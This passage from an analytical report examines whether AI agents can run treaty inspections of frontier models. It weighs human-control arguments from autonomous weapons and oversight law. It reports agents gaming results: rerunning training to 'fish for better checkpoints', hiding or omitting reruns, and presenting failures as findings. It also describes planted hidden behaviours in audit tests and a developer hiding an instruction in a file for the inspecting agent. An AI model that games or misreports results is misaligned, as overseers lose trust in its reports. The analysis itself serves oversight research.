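It is less clear that an agent would notice the problem unless a person prompted it. In Epoch's October test, GPT-6 Astra designed a small experiment on other models and gave them too few tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes), so 22% of the runs returned no answer. Hong and colleagues report that Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. In an inspection, the same mistake could let a model pass when it should have failed.

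Anthropic's other two auditing agents had mixed results when they looked for problems that researchers had planted in models. One holds hundreds of probing conversations in parallel, and it found seven of ten planted behaviours. The other investigates a model in a more open-ended way, with tools that include looking at its internal workings. *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* gives its success rate as 13% in a game where it had to find a hidden problem. People aren't an easy alternative, because human audits are slow and hard to validate, according to Anthropic. The company has since released 56 models with hidden behaviours for testing such agents, and says that basic questions, including which tools are worth using, are still wide open.

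Dividing an inspection among several agents could make this step worse. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine, in which a manager agent gave parts of a job to eight programmer agents. One job was to write software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient under $1,000, but no software could do both.

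Teams caught fewer cases than single agents. The gap was 59 percentage points for Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, about 35 for two others, and at most about five for the two weakest. On a second job, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points. We therefore can't tell from how capable a model is how well a team of its copies will behave.

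To find out why, Srinivasan and colleagues had another AI model read every agent's log and record what the agent did, with a quotation as evidence. Agents in teams tested the finished software less often, noticed harmful results less often, and were less likely to fix those they noticed. These three behaviours accounted for 84% of the gap in the sepsis task, but much less of it in the news task. Reviewing each other's work and talking in a group chat didn't reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to put one agent in charge of the whole system's safety and have the manager write a safety specification for everyone.

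The study covers only Claude models, and they were building software rather than inspecting anything. But the same failure could plausibly happen in the hacking test. One agent might build the networks, another run the model and a third count the retrieved files, all correctly, while none of them investigates why nine attempts stopped halfway.

### Estimating the uncertainty

The inspectors change the prompt so that the model stops refusing, check the change on the practice networks, and run the test again on 50 new networks. They use new networks because retrying only the failed attempts would push the score up. This time the model breaks into 27 of the 50, or 54%.

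That is over the limit, but perhaps only by luck. For a success rate *p* over *n* networks, the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which here is √(0.54 × 0.46/50), or about 7 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, from 40% to 68%, so the model's true rate could easily be below half. If it had broken into 540 of 1,000 networks, the interval would be 51% to 57%, entirely above the limit.

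Running the model ten times on each of the 50 networks would help less than it seems. If it always broke into the same 27 and failed on the rest, the inspectors would have 500 results but would know no more about other networks than they did from the original 50. For this problem, NIST recommends generalised linear mixed models, which estimate how much of the variation comes from the tasks and how much from the AI. In a simple version, the log-odds of success are the AI's ability minus the task's difficulty. NIST tried the method on 22 leading AI models and three benchmarks, and found that in many cases it measured the uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

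An agent can do these calculations easily, but there is a risk that it will also choose which runs to include. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave two models 3,000 hours of computing time each to invent a better way of training AI. Both struggled, then repeated nearly identical training runs so that random variation would make a useless method look better. Their logs show that this was a deliberate attempt to inflate the results. Claude Fable 5 wrote that its reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints".

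The hacking test would be just as easy to manipulate. A model with a true success rate of 54% has about a one-in-three chance of scoring 50% or less on 50 networks. An agent that ran the whole test three times and reported only the lowest score would clear the model about 70% of the time, and every number in its report could still be accurate.

### Writing the finding and judging compliance

A careful finding might be that the model, with its safeguards off and eight hours for each attempt, retrieved the file from 27 of 50 simulated networks, with a 95% interval of 40% to 68%. A careless summary of the same test might be that the model can break into most well-defended companies, and a government that read only that summary would think the treaty breach was obvious.

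Agents write fluently and can already do parts of this step. Epoch dropped a simple chart-making task from its test because Claude Fable 5.1 usually makes an acceptable chart on the first try, and staff now use AI for some of this work. Agents have more trouble deciding what the evidence supports. In the Owen and Bye experiment, Fable 5 mentioned its reruns only in passing in its report, and GPT-5.6 Sol left its reruns out. The agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues presented negative results as real findings, although their experiments were too small to support them.

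Those agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers dozens of times. The reviewers never accepted a draft, and they raised many of the objections that the human authors made later. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and carrying on. An AI reviewer may be useful for checking a finding, as long as the agent that wrote the finding doesn't decide how to handle the objections.

The interval includes 50%, so the compliance judgement depends on whether the inspectorate must prove a breach or the developer must prove there was none. The developer might also argue that the public only gets the model with its safeguards on, and that those safeguards block nearly every attack. If the agreement doesn't mention safeguards, more testing can't resolve this dispute.

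The Network's guidance does not cover how to interpret results, even for ordinary evaluations. It would also be difficult to measure how well an agent judges compliance, because researchers usually score agents against a known right answer and states would first have to agree on one.

### Measurement and choices of standard

One way to separate the two is to ask whether more data or a closer look at the logs would settle a disagreement between two competent inspectors. If so, they disagree about a measurement. If they could share every log and still disagree, they are probably applying different standards.

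By this test, confirming the model, running the attempts, looking into odd results and calculating the uncertainty are mainly measurement. So is grading when a program can check the answer, and so is most of the search for better prompts. Deciding what to test, choosing representative tasks, grading open-ended answers, wording the finding and judging compliance all require someone to choose a standard. Some mainly technical steps also involve smaller choices of this kind, such as how much a model may change before it needs a new test, when to stop improving the prompts, or whether 95% confidence is enough.

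AI agents can be unreliable at measurement as well as at judgments about standards. Astra's token budget and the repeated training runs were both failures of measurement, though Anthropic's agent wrote mostly sound tests once a researcher had told it what to test for. Another inspector with the full logs could find the measurement failures by noticing the empty answers or counting the extra runs. But the inspector couldn't determine from the logs whether a "well-defended" network needs a security team on duty at night, because that depends on what the states meant to prohibit.

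## Do the reasons for human control over weapons apply to inspections?

A few authors have already applied the idea of meaningful human control outside weapons. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025) reports that the human rights lawyer Christof Heyns argued in 2017 that the idea should guide the use of AI generally. Project Ploughshares' *Meaningful human control and AI-enabled warfare* notes that the phrase now appears in debates about self-driving cars and medicine.

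The closest comparison with inspections comes from two law scholars in Kazakhstan. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and Emerging Technologies*, Bolat and Saimova (2026) consider drones and AI programs that gather evidence on whether a state is giving up its nuclear weapons. Human control in war is mainly about choosing targets and applying force, but they argue that in verification it is about producing evidence and assessing compliance. At a minimum, they say, officials must authorise the machine's task, area and rules, be able to supervise and override it, and sign off its assessment before anyone treats it as evidence or takes enforcement action.

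Bolat and Saimova also want this involvement to be "continuous", which is more than governments in Geneva could agree on for weapons. That seems odd, since a wrong strike does more direct harm than a wrong reading. They don't discuss tests of AI models, and they apply the concept more or less unchanged, without asking whether each reason for controlling weapons also holds for verification. Nobody seems to have published that comparison, so this section has to draw on the separate literatures on weapons and verification.

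### Can anyone undo a mistake?

If the commander's radar munition hits a fishing boat, an inquiry might lead to better software or compensation for the families, but the crew will still be dead. This is the clearest reason to involve a person before a strike and not only afterwards.

In the hacking test, by contrast, the misleading first score of 42% hurt nobody, because an inspector found the model's refusals before anyone acted on the score. An inspectorate can tolerate this kind of mistake from an agent if somebody is likely to catch it in time and can still repeat the test. Repeating it requires an exact copy of the model and some tasks the model hasn't seen. If the developer has deleted the model, inspectors may never get a second result.

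Mistakes get harder to undo once governments respond to them. Bolat and Saimova point out that verification findings can feed into sanctions and criminal prosecutions. A government can lift sanctions, but this won't restore a company that went bankrupt in the meantime, and an air strike on a data centre couldn't be undone. An article in War on the Rocks, an online magazine about defence, describes parties agreeing beforehand what counts as a significant breach and what consequences follow. This would make responses more predictable, but if the consequences were automatic, it would also leave less time to catch a false finding.

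Irreversibility is therefore a good reason for a person to approve a finding before governments act on it, but a weak reason for a person to run the test.

### Whom does the law address?

Humanitarian law places some duties on individuals, such as those who plan an attack, and the ICRC concludes that these people can't delegate the legal decision to a machine. The researcher León Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues in the Asser Institute's *AI Is killing autonomously. Time for new rules* (2026) that humanitarian and criminal law both rely heavily on human decisions and intent. If nobody chose the target, a court may struggle to find anyone with the intent that a war crime requires.

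An inspection treaty can place its duties on an organisation instead. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, and its model agreement requires "the Agency" to take every precaution to protect commercial secrets. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes the model agreement as a precedent for an AI treaty. The IAEA could meet this duty with a trained clerk, a locked cabinet or encryption software. If an AI treaty similarly required the inspectorate to test certain models, the inspectorate could comply by having AI agents do all the testing.

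The difference isn't absolute. Humanitarian law also binds states, and Castellanos-Jankiewicz wants more enforceable duties for states and liability for the companies that develop the weapons, which would make weapons law a little more like inspection law. But lawyers can argue that the law of war already includes a human role, whereas an inspection treaty may include one only if its drafters write it in.

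### Dignity

The ICRC's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026) calls for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The principle in its title doesn't depend on how often machines make mistakes. Even if a drone could recognise enemy fighters more reliably than any soldier, opponents would still object that it kills a man for matching a pattern, when nobody has considered him as a person or had the chance to spare him. Campaigners call this "digital dehumanisation".

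One reply is that an artillery crew shelling a map reference doesn't consider its victims individually either. Supporters of human control can answer that the crew at least knows what it means to kill somebody, and has decided to do it. Better software will probably never satisfy people who accept this answer.

The dignity argument barely applies to the hacking test, because counting how often a model retrieves a file is not a decision about whether someone lives or dies. A false finding might eventually lead to deaths, but so might a wrong weather forecast, and few people think forecasting by computer violates human dignity.

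In inspections, the argument from dignity applies most closely to the people around the model. An engineer whom inspectors suspect of hiding a second copy of the model could lose her job or go to prison. She could reasonably want a person to hear her explanation, even if an AI agent were better at detecting lies. Dignity is therefore a reason to have humans conduct interviews and hearings, but not to have them grade ten thousand answers.

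### Who answers for the result?

The Asser Institute describes an attack near Bakhmut, Ukraine, about two years ago in which a swarm of ten autonomous drones killed at least two fighters. It was probably the first time autonomous drones had killed people. "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead," a Ukrainian drone maker said of the selected area.

Suppose the swarm killed a man who was trying to surrender. The person who launched it could say he never chose that man, the programmer could say she had never heard of the field, and the manufacturer could say its product worked as designed. Each would have a point, which is why supporters of human control want someone to be responsible for the decision. In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026) cites the common view that a human in the loop helps ensure that an actual person is accountable.

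Inspections could easily produce the same excuses. A developer accused of a breach might ask why the inspectorate discarded its first set of results. The AI agent that recommended this might no longer have a memory of the case, the inspector might have signed only the cover page, and the company that made the agent might refuse to discuss its customers. A state facing sanctions deserves a better answer, so this reason for human control applies to inspections almost unchanged.

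Accountability can mean taking the blame or giving reasons, and giving reasons matters more in an inspection. Punishing an inspector does little for a wrongly accused state, which mainly needs to know how she reached the finding and how to get it corrected. Bolat and Saimova describe two American cases. In 2015, Iowa's supreme court upheld an automated speed camera scheme in which the camera's evidence created a presumption that the accused could rebut. A year later, Wisconsin's supreme court let judges consult a secret formula for scoring offenders' risk, but only as one factor among others and with warnings about its limits. Neither court insisted that a person take the measurement; they were more concerned that people be able to dispute it or give it less weight.

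By analogy, someone at the inspectorate must have read enough of the evidence to defend the finding, though she needn't have run the test herself. If her approval is only nominal, she is there to take the blame for the finding but can't give the reasons for it. The developer must also be able to use the logs to challenge the finding.

### Conditions nobody foresaw

Devitt quotes the ICRC's concern that users of autonomous weapons have difficulty "anticipating and limiting their effects". A person watching can respond when an ambulance parks beside the radar, even if no rule mentions ambulances.

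An inspection is more controlled than a battlefield because the inspectors build the simulated networks themselves, and no ambulance will arrive unexpectedly. But the model they are testing may be unlike any earlier one. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026) observe in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* that the chemical weapons treaty's 1997 inspection protocols still largely hold because the weapons haven't fundamentally changed. They estimate that AI capabilities change on a cycle of 6 to 24 months, so inspection procedures would need constant revision. An agent that graded last year's models well could encounter behaviour that its rubric doesn't cover.

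So this reason applies too, though it leads to a different rule. A missile in its last seconds of flight can't wait for advice, but an evaluation agent that finds a log it can't classify can stop and ask an inspector, usually with only a short delay. It's harder when the agent doesn't recognise that a log is a new kind, because it will classify the log as a familiar kind and ask nobody. To catch this, an inspector would have to check some apparently ordinary logs, and she might miss it as well.

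### Time to think

The philosopher Peter Asaro, whom Devitt quotes, argued in 2012 that anyone who decides to use lethal force needs enough time to deliberate. Devitt explains that training can't fully make up for a lack of time, because it can make soldiers' quick reactions automatic but barely speeds up careful reasoning. When a missile is seconds from the frigate, there may be no time to deliberate.

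Inspectors usually have an afternoon, or even a month, to make a decision. They can pause a test, replay the log and ask a colleague, so the need for speed, which is the main practical reason for leaving a decision to a machine, is much weaker than it is with weapons. Inspectors will sometimes have less time. One question in the War on the Rocks article is whether detection would come soon enough to be useful, and a finding may come too late if it arrives a week after the developer has published the model's weights.

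A large volume of logs can also use up the time. If the test produces 10,000 logs and each takes six minutes to read, one person would need 1,000 hours, or about six months of full-time work, to read them all. Most of the logs will be too dull to hold anyone's attention. Devitt mentions an uncrewed boat, the Bluebottle, that crosses the ocean by itself and hands over to a remote operator for tasks such as avoiding a collision. An agent could similarly skip the uneventful logs and show an inspector the rest, but the agent would then decide which logs are uneventful.

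### The developer wants to pass

Inspections also raise problems that the weapons debate doesn't prepare us for. Enemies use decoys to deceive weapons, but they don't normally supply the weapons' sensors. A developer under inspection may supply the model, the computers and most of the records. Baker and colleagues warn that chip designers, manufacturers, cloud providers and users might all collude against the inspectors if their government organised it.

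Bolat and Saimova give an example from nuclear verification in which somebody feeds false satellite-navigation signals to an inspection drone. The drone takes genuine measurements but attaches them to the wrong location, and everything in the record looks plausible. In the hacking test, the developer might provide authentic logs from a weaker model, or hide an instruction in a file for the agent that reads it to ignore what comes next.

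The developer also has the easier claim to prove. As *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) explains, a state can prove that it has a capability by demonstrating it, but proving that it lacks one is much harder.

A developer that obtained the inspectorate's agent could also practise against it, running thousands of private trials until it found something the agent misses. Baker and colleagues describe the resulting dilemma, which is that publishing the methods lets everybody test and trust them but also helps a cheat to prepare. Questions that an inspector thinks of on the day are harder to rehearse against. This is a reason, separate from those in the weapons debate, for a person to do some of the investigation.

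### An evaluator with the same flaw

An evaluation agent may be closely related to the model it is testing, a problem that doesn't arise between a weapon and its target. The two may come from the same company or have learned from much the same data. AI graders already show some bias towards models like themselves. A shared blind spot could be worse, because nobody would see any bias in the scores.

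Suppose an agent misses 10% of the faults hidden in models and a human reader misses 30%. If their errors are independent, only 3% of the faults will get past both. A second copy of the agent would be a much better reader than the human, but it would miss the same faults as the first, so adding it would leave the figure near 10%. A mediocre human check can be worth having because it misses different faults. The benefit shrinks if the human reads the agent's conclusion first and lets it guide her, and an agent from an unrelated developer might provide some of the same benefit more cheaply.

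### Two ways to be wrong

Rules for weapons generally have a safe default, which is not to fire. If the commander doubts that the radar is military, she should hold fire, and a human veto usually reduces the danger to civilians. A veto can sometimes be the more dangerous choice, as when a captain stops his ship's gun from firing and may lose the ship, but the Geneva drafts are mostly written on the assumption that human intervention will prevent harm.

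In an inspection, failing to report a breach can do as much harm as reporting one wrongly. A false alarm may lead to punishment for an innocent developer, while a missed breach may lead to the release of a dangerous model, and nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded. Suppose the inspectorate is cautious and reports a breach only if the whole 95% interval for the model's break-in rate lies above the 50% limit. In a test on 50 networks, the model would have to break into at least 32. A model with a true rate of exactly 50%, which is within the limit, would be wrongly reported about 3% of the time. But a model with a true rate of 60%, well over the limit, would go unreported about two times in three.

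Requiring a person to approve every finding can also favor the developer. An inspector who is unsure, overworked or frightened can decline to sign, and the developer then releases the model. Withholding approval for an attack protects the people it would have hit, but withholding approval for a finding may protect only the developer. A treaty that requires human approval therefore also has to specify what happens while the inspector hesitates, for example whether the release must wait.

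### Will rival states accept the result?

An inspection finding is of little use unless governments that dislike each other accept it, or at least find it awkward to reject, whereas a commander doesn't need the enemy to agree that a target is lawful before attacking it.

Physical evidence used to make inspection findings harder to dispute. Under a 1987 missile treaty, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet factory at Votkinsk and checked whether trucks leaving the gate carried a banned missile. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that arms control has relied on measurements that trained experts can check against objective standards. AI has no equivalent, and even methods for looking inside a model don't yet produce evidence that all experts would accept. When a measurement can be disputed, people look more closely at who made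 it.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues examined 99 verification arrangements from treaties dating from 1959 to 2015. In treaties between two states, the parties almost always inspect each other. Only 4.9% of those arrangements use inspectors from an institution, compared with 47.4% in treaties with more parties. Andersson Sundén and colleagues argue that a neutral secretariat's findings are harder to dismiss as political. Using the same data, Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues found in *Who Watches?* that institutions ran only 21% of all the arrangements but carried out 9 of 13 challenge verifications, in which one party demands a check on another. They think this suggests that institutional credibility matters in hostile cases. That may be right, but 13 cases are few, and the pattern could just reflect how treaties with many parties work.

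This evidence is about who employs the inspectors. Every inspector in the data was human, so it doesn't show that inspectors must be human. A neutral body would have trouble looking neutral if it relied on an American AI agent to test Chinese models, or on a Chinese agent to test American ones. Putting a human inspector's name on the report wouldn't help much if everybody knew the agent had written it.

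The IAEA's *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Verification*, which summarises a January 2025 workshop, concludes that AI can't replace inspectors or recommend conclusions about a state's compliance, and that people must keep control of the findings. Some of its reasons are less convincing now, such as the claim that AI only generates patterns and doesn't reason, but states still need to trust the IAEA. The summary doesn't separate reasons based on AI's limits from reasons based on trust, so it is hard to tell how much of the IAEA's position should still apply as AI improves.

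### Could more human control make findings worse?

Human inspectors also have weaknesses, and some people who want strong verification would prefer fewer inspectors, partly because of concerns about secrecy. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), Soviet objections to on-site inspections held up arms control during the Cold War, and in the 1990s the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied against biological weapons inspections to protect its trade secrets. According to Lawfare, computing methods that keep the data hidden are a great improvement on inspectors who look at it themselves. Baker and colleagues add that an inspectorate can wipe an AI auditor's memory after an inspection. For human auditors, the most extreme precaution they mention is physically isolating volunteers.

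Secrecy is a greater concern for some inspection jobs than for others. *Verification for International AI Governance* argues that an inspector who walks through a data centre will see little beyond the layout and hardware she was sent to check. The greater risk comes from people who read code or examine models, because they could leave with valuable information. If a treaty required human readers for everything, developers might allow less access, which would weaken the findings.

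Money could also affect an inspector's judgement. Andersson Sundén and colleagues report that nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The researchers are mainly worried about recruitment, but an inspector who hopes to join one of these companies also has a reason not to annoy it, particularly if her job is time-limited, as chemical weapons inspectors' jobs are.

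Governments can be timid too. Andersson Sundén and colleagues say states have tended not to demand challenge inspections of a violator with a powerful patron. They would have unusual patterns in computing use trigger an inspection automatically, so that no state has to make the accusation. This deliberately removes a human decision, which seems sensible here because the trigger only starts an inspection and doesn't determine guilt.

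These are strong objections to having people do every measurement by hand and to letting one inspector quietly change a score, but they are weaker reasons for leaving people out. Somebody has to build, configure and update the agent, so a government that can no longer pressure the inspector will pressure that person instead. A corrupt update could spoil every inspection until somebody notices, while a corrupt inspector may spoil only a few cases. However, an inspectorate can test agents on thousands of planted violations before using them, which it can't do with an inspector's honesty.

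Pressure is easier to resist, or at least to detect, if neither the agent nor the inspector can alter the result unseen. Suppose a minister asks the inspector to change the agent's score of 54% to "inconclusive". If the original score stays on file and she must give written reasons for departing from it, she can still do what he wants, but her colleagues can see that she did.

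## How do other treaties and laws decide what a person must do?

The International Data Centre in Vienna looks for secret nuclear explosions under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996. Its computers list possible events, and its analysts revise the list. The centre already keeps both versions on file, so governments can compare them. Other treaties and laws give people quite different jobs, such as voting on whether a state has broken its commitments or confirming a facial recognition match.

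### A bulletin that analysts must review

The test ban treaty's protocol requires its data centre to apply both automatic processing and "interactive human analysis" to its data, and lists the products the centre must issue. It leaves governments to make the final judgement about what an event was. The treaty has never entered into force, because several states that must ratify it first haven't done so, but the centre has published reviewed bulletins since 2000.

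The data come from stations that record vibrations in the ground, the oceans and the air. According to *Waveform data processing and analysis*, a guide from the treaty's organisation, CTBTO, software looks for signals at each station and works out which signals from different stations came from the same event. It issues three lists of events, one, four and six hours after the data arrive, each using more data than the one before. People don't work on the results until all three lists have been issued.

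Analysts then review every event on the third list. They discard events that never happened, correct locations, separate events that the software merged, and search for events it missed. CTBTO's *Data processing International Data Centre* gives slower times for the automatic lists (two, six and twelve hours) and puts the reviewed bulletin at four to six days after an event. On either set of times, a government can use the automatic lists on the same day or wait less than a week for the reviewed bulletin.

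According to the CTBTO, the review cuts the number of events by about half. Rambolamanana, Wang and colleagues (2023) found in *Insights on Manually Added Events by IDC Analysts* that about 20% of the events in the analysts' bulletin were missing from the third automatic list. Together, these figures imply that for every 100 events on the automatic list, the bulletin has about 50, including ten that analysts added by hand, so analysts must have rejected about 60 of the original 100. This estimate is rough because the figures come from different years and slightly different versions of the bulletin, but it is close to the rate in *Expert-Guided Class-Conditional Goodness-of-Fit Scores for Interpretable Classification with Informative Missingness* (2026), a study of seismic monitoring in which experts rejected more than 58% of the automatic events.

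According to the study, one cause of the false events is that the software uses only data from stations that detected something, whereas an expert also notices when a station that should have detected an explosion recorded nothing. The researchers want the software to account for these missing detections too. If they succeed, analysts will make fewer corrections, and an outsider may find it harder to tell whether the software has improved or the analysts have stopped checking its results.

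All this takes a lot of staff work. In a poster, Qorbani counts 945,000 events in the analysts' fuller bulletin over 25 years, or roughly 100 a day. Of these, 760,000 reached the final bulletin. Graham and Le Bras, in *Twenty years of IDC Reviewed Event Bulletin (REB) statistics*, list four stages of human work: a first pass, a scan, a review and a quality check.

The analysts still miss some events. *International Data Centre* (2012) compared their official bulletin with a list from a different automatic method. The list had about 5,000 entries, too many for analysts to review in full. They reviewed 109 and confirmed 38 events that were missing from the bulletin.

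After the human review, software sets aside events that look natural. It checks, for example, the pattern of waves, which differs between earthquakes and explosions, and the depth, since nobody can set off a bomb hundreds of kilometres underground. Villagrán, Mialle and Graham report that this screening removes 32% of the reviewed events and leaves 14% as possibly suspicious. Another 35% are too small to screen, and there is too little data on the remaining 19%.

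Governments then decide whether an event was a nuclear test. A country with its own seismologists can reanalyse the raw data if it distrusts the centre, but one without any may have to rely almost entirely on the bulletin and the screening. Its "final judgement" could then amount to accepting the centre's results.

### A council that judges what inspectors report

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 separates facts from judgement more formally. Part II of its Verification Annex gives inspectors ten days after an inspection to write a final report, which may contain only facts relevant to compliance (paragraph 62). Inspectors who disagree may attach their own observations, and the inspected state may add comments. If the facts suggest a breach, the head of the treaty's organisation must tell the Executive Council (paragraph 65).

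The Council has 41 member governments and decides matters of substance by a two-thirds majority. Under Article VIII, paragraph 36, it consults the state concerned and can ask it to fix the problem by a deadline. It can also refer the case to the conference of all the parties or, if the matter is grave and urgent, to the United Nations. After a challenge inspection, Article IX, paragraph 22 requires the Council to consider whether a breach occurred and whether the accuser abused its right to request the inspection.

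The same article sensibly lets a challenge inspection go ahead if governments can't agree to stop it. Once a state requests one, the Council has twelve hours to block it, which takes the votes of three-quarters of its members, or 31 governments. Under a consensus rule like the one in Geneva, a single government could prevent the inspection.

Separating facts from judgement protects inspectors, who can report what was in a tank without accusing anybody of breaking a treaty. But some facts, such as who used a chemical weapon, leave very little to judge. The fact-finding mission that the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) set up in 2014 to investigate attacks in Syria had a mandate to establish whether chemical weapons had been used, but not by whom. In 2018, the treaty's parties voted to let OPCW staff identify those responsible. Two years later, OPCW investigators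 reported reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had dropped sarin and chlorine on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017.

The investigators left the response to the convention's political bodies, as they were meant to. The Council gave Syria 90 days to declare its weapons. Syria did not, and in April 2021 the conference suspended Syria's voting rights. Still, once the report had named the air force, no government could accept the facts and seriously argue that Syria had complied, so opponents had to attack the investigation itself.

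An AI agreement would have the same problem if it set a precise limit. Once an inspectorate reports that a model is clearly over the limit, its council has little left to decide, so whoever produced the number has largely settled the case. The convention doesn't help much, because it was written for human inspectors. Its annex defines an inspector as an individual, which would stop an AI agent from holding the post but wouldn't stop an individual from signing a report that an agent had written.

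### When does a score count as the decision?

EU data protection law deals more directly with a person who accepts whatever a computer recommends. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company might try to avoid this rule by having a computer calculate a score and someone else make the formal decision.

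*Case C‑634/21* (2023), a judgment of the EU's Court of Justice, concerned a woman who was refused a loan after the lender received negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told her her credit score and described its method in broad terms, but called the weighting of the factors a trade secret. It also said that its customers made the actual decisions.

The Court held that calculating the score can itself be the automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, nobody would have to explain it properly, because SCHUFA could say it hadn't decided anything and the bank wouldn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

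Scoring of this kind is therefore unlawful unless it is necessary for a contract, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. The safeguards include the person's rights to have a human intervene, to give their own view and to contest the decision.

This test is hard to satisfy with a signature because it depends on how much the score affects the outcome, which also makes it hard to apply. Verfassungsblog (2023) pointed out that the Court relied on a factual finding about how banks behaved, and a finding about one set of banks doesn't establish how another lender uses its scores. In *Kein Unterlassungsanspruch gegen automatisiertes Scoring* (2025), the Munich appeal court OLG München saw no right to an injunction against scoring unless the claimant could identify a decision that relied decisively on the score.

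Some cases are easier to decide because no human took part. datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe* describes an Austrian who applied online to an energy supplier, which confirmed the application and then rejected it within about a minute. Austria's data protection authority reconstructed the process, found that no human was involved, and prohibited the credit agency from scoring the applicant for such decisions without consent.

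In October 2026, Germany's Federal Court of Justice made it easier for consumers to prove that a SCHUFA score led a company to refuse them a contract. Hubrig (2026), in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, explains that courts will now presume the score was the reason if the company refuses shortly after SCHUFA sends it. But consumers can demand a deeper explanation of the calculation only after a score has harmed them. Schebitz (2026), in *SCHUFA-Auskunft*, notes that the court partly set aside four earlier judgments and sent the cases back for another hearing.

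Even with good evidence, the test can't distinguish a person who defers to a score from one who agrees with it. Suppose one loan officer studies every file and refuses 97 of 100 applicants with low scores, because the scores are accurate. Another officer refuses the same 97 without opening a file. The outcomes are identical, so the score counts as decisive in both cases. To tell the officers apart, someone would have to check what each does when a score is wrong.

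Article 22 protects only individuals, so neither a company nor a state could use it against an AI inspectorate. But if a council accepted an evaluation agent's conclusion in almost every case, a state could reasonably use the Court's reasoning to argue that the agent had made the compliance judgement.

Article 22 may also be weakened. The European Commission proposed rewriting it so that it would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions, according to the digital rights group EDRi (2026). EDRi's later analysis, *The Digital Omnibus*, reports that a draft compromise among member states dropped the proposed change.

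### The power to overrule a machine

The EU's AI Act approaches the problem from the other side and asks whether a person is able to overrule the system. The text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires developers to design high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it goes wrong
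- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard or reverse the output, or not use the system at all
- stop the system safely.

The article's list covers information and the power to decide otherwise, which are two of the three things missing from a nominal approval. The article doesn't mention the third, which is time. A reviewer with excellent training, a clear screen and a stop button could satisfy everything on the list and still have only ten seconds for each case.

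For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other features, Article 14 also sets how many people must check a match. If a stadium camera matches a visitor to a list of banned fans, the stadium may not act on the match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The requirement doesn't apply to police, migration, border or asylum uses where EU or national law considers it disproportionate, so it may be weakest where a wrong match could lead to detention.

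A recital reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya allows the two people to work for the same body and one of them to be the system's operator, so the operator and a colleague at the next desk could satisfy the rule. An auditor can easily check that a log contains two names, but would find it much harder to establish whether the colleague looked at the photographs before hearing the operator's opinion.

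None of these rules apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which cites delays in preparing technical standards, sets 2 December 2027 as the start date for the rules on uses listed in the Act, including the two-person check. The rules for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as lifts, start on 2 August 2028. For systems intended for public authorities that were already in use before the rules apply, developers and users have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

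There is also no settled way to test compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range from simple checklists to expensive experiments that measure whether the oversight works. A checklist could confirm that the stop button exists, but it would take an experiment to show whether anyone presses it in time. Even then, the result might not hold for an office with different staff and a longer queue.

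### Can people do what oversight rules ask of them?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2021), a professor at the University of Michigan, surveyed 40 such policies. He found evidence suggesting that people mostly can't do the oversight these policies require. He thinks many of the policies also do harm, because they legitimise faulty or controversial systems. An agency can answer its critics by pointing to the official who reviews each result, and the official takes the blame when something goes wrong.

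Green and his co-author also warned against presenting even "meaningful" human involvement as an antidote to AI harm, in an article quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *The False Comfort of Human Oversight as an Antidote to A.I. Harm* (2021). Green gave a practical reason in the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025), where he said that the people who review decisions to ban Gmail accounts have tight schedules and many cases. Spatola's *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (2026) similarly criticizes new American rules for government AI for tending to assume that a human reviewer keeps accountability intact.

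The objection is illustrated by the inspector from the first section, who has an afternoon to approve four hundred draft findings. If she works for four hours, she has 36 seconds for each. If she approves them all, the inspectorate can say that a human approved every finding, and it may look more trustworthy than an inspectorate that openly left the work to an agent.

The analysts in Vienna are the best counterexample to Green's claim about ability. They reject more than half of the events the software proposes and add others it missed, so some people can correct software. But they are specialists who have days to work and can examine the evidence themselves. An analyst can look at a station's recording and see that a supposed explosion is noise, while a judge looking at a defendant's risk score can't see whether he will commit another crime. Green's objection is probably strongest where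 the reviewer has no independent way to tell when the software is wrong.

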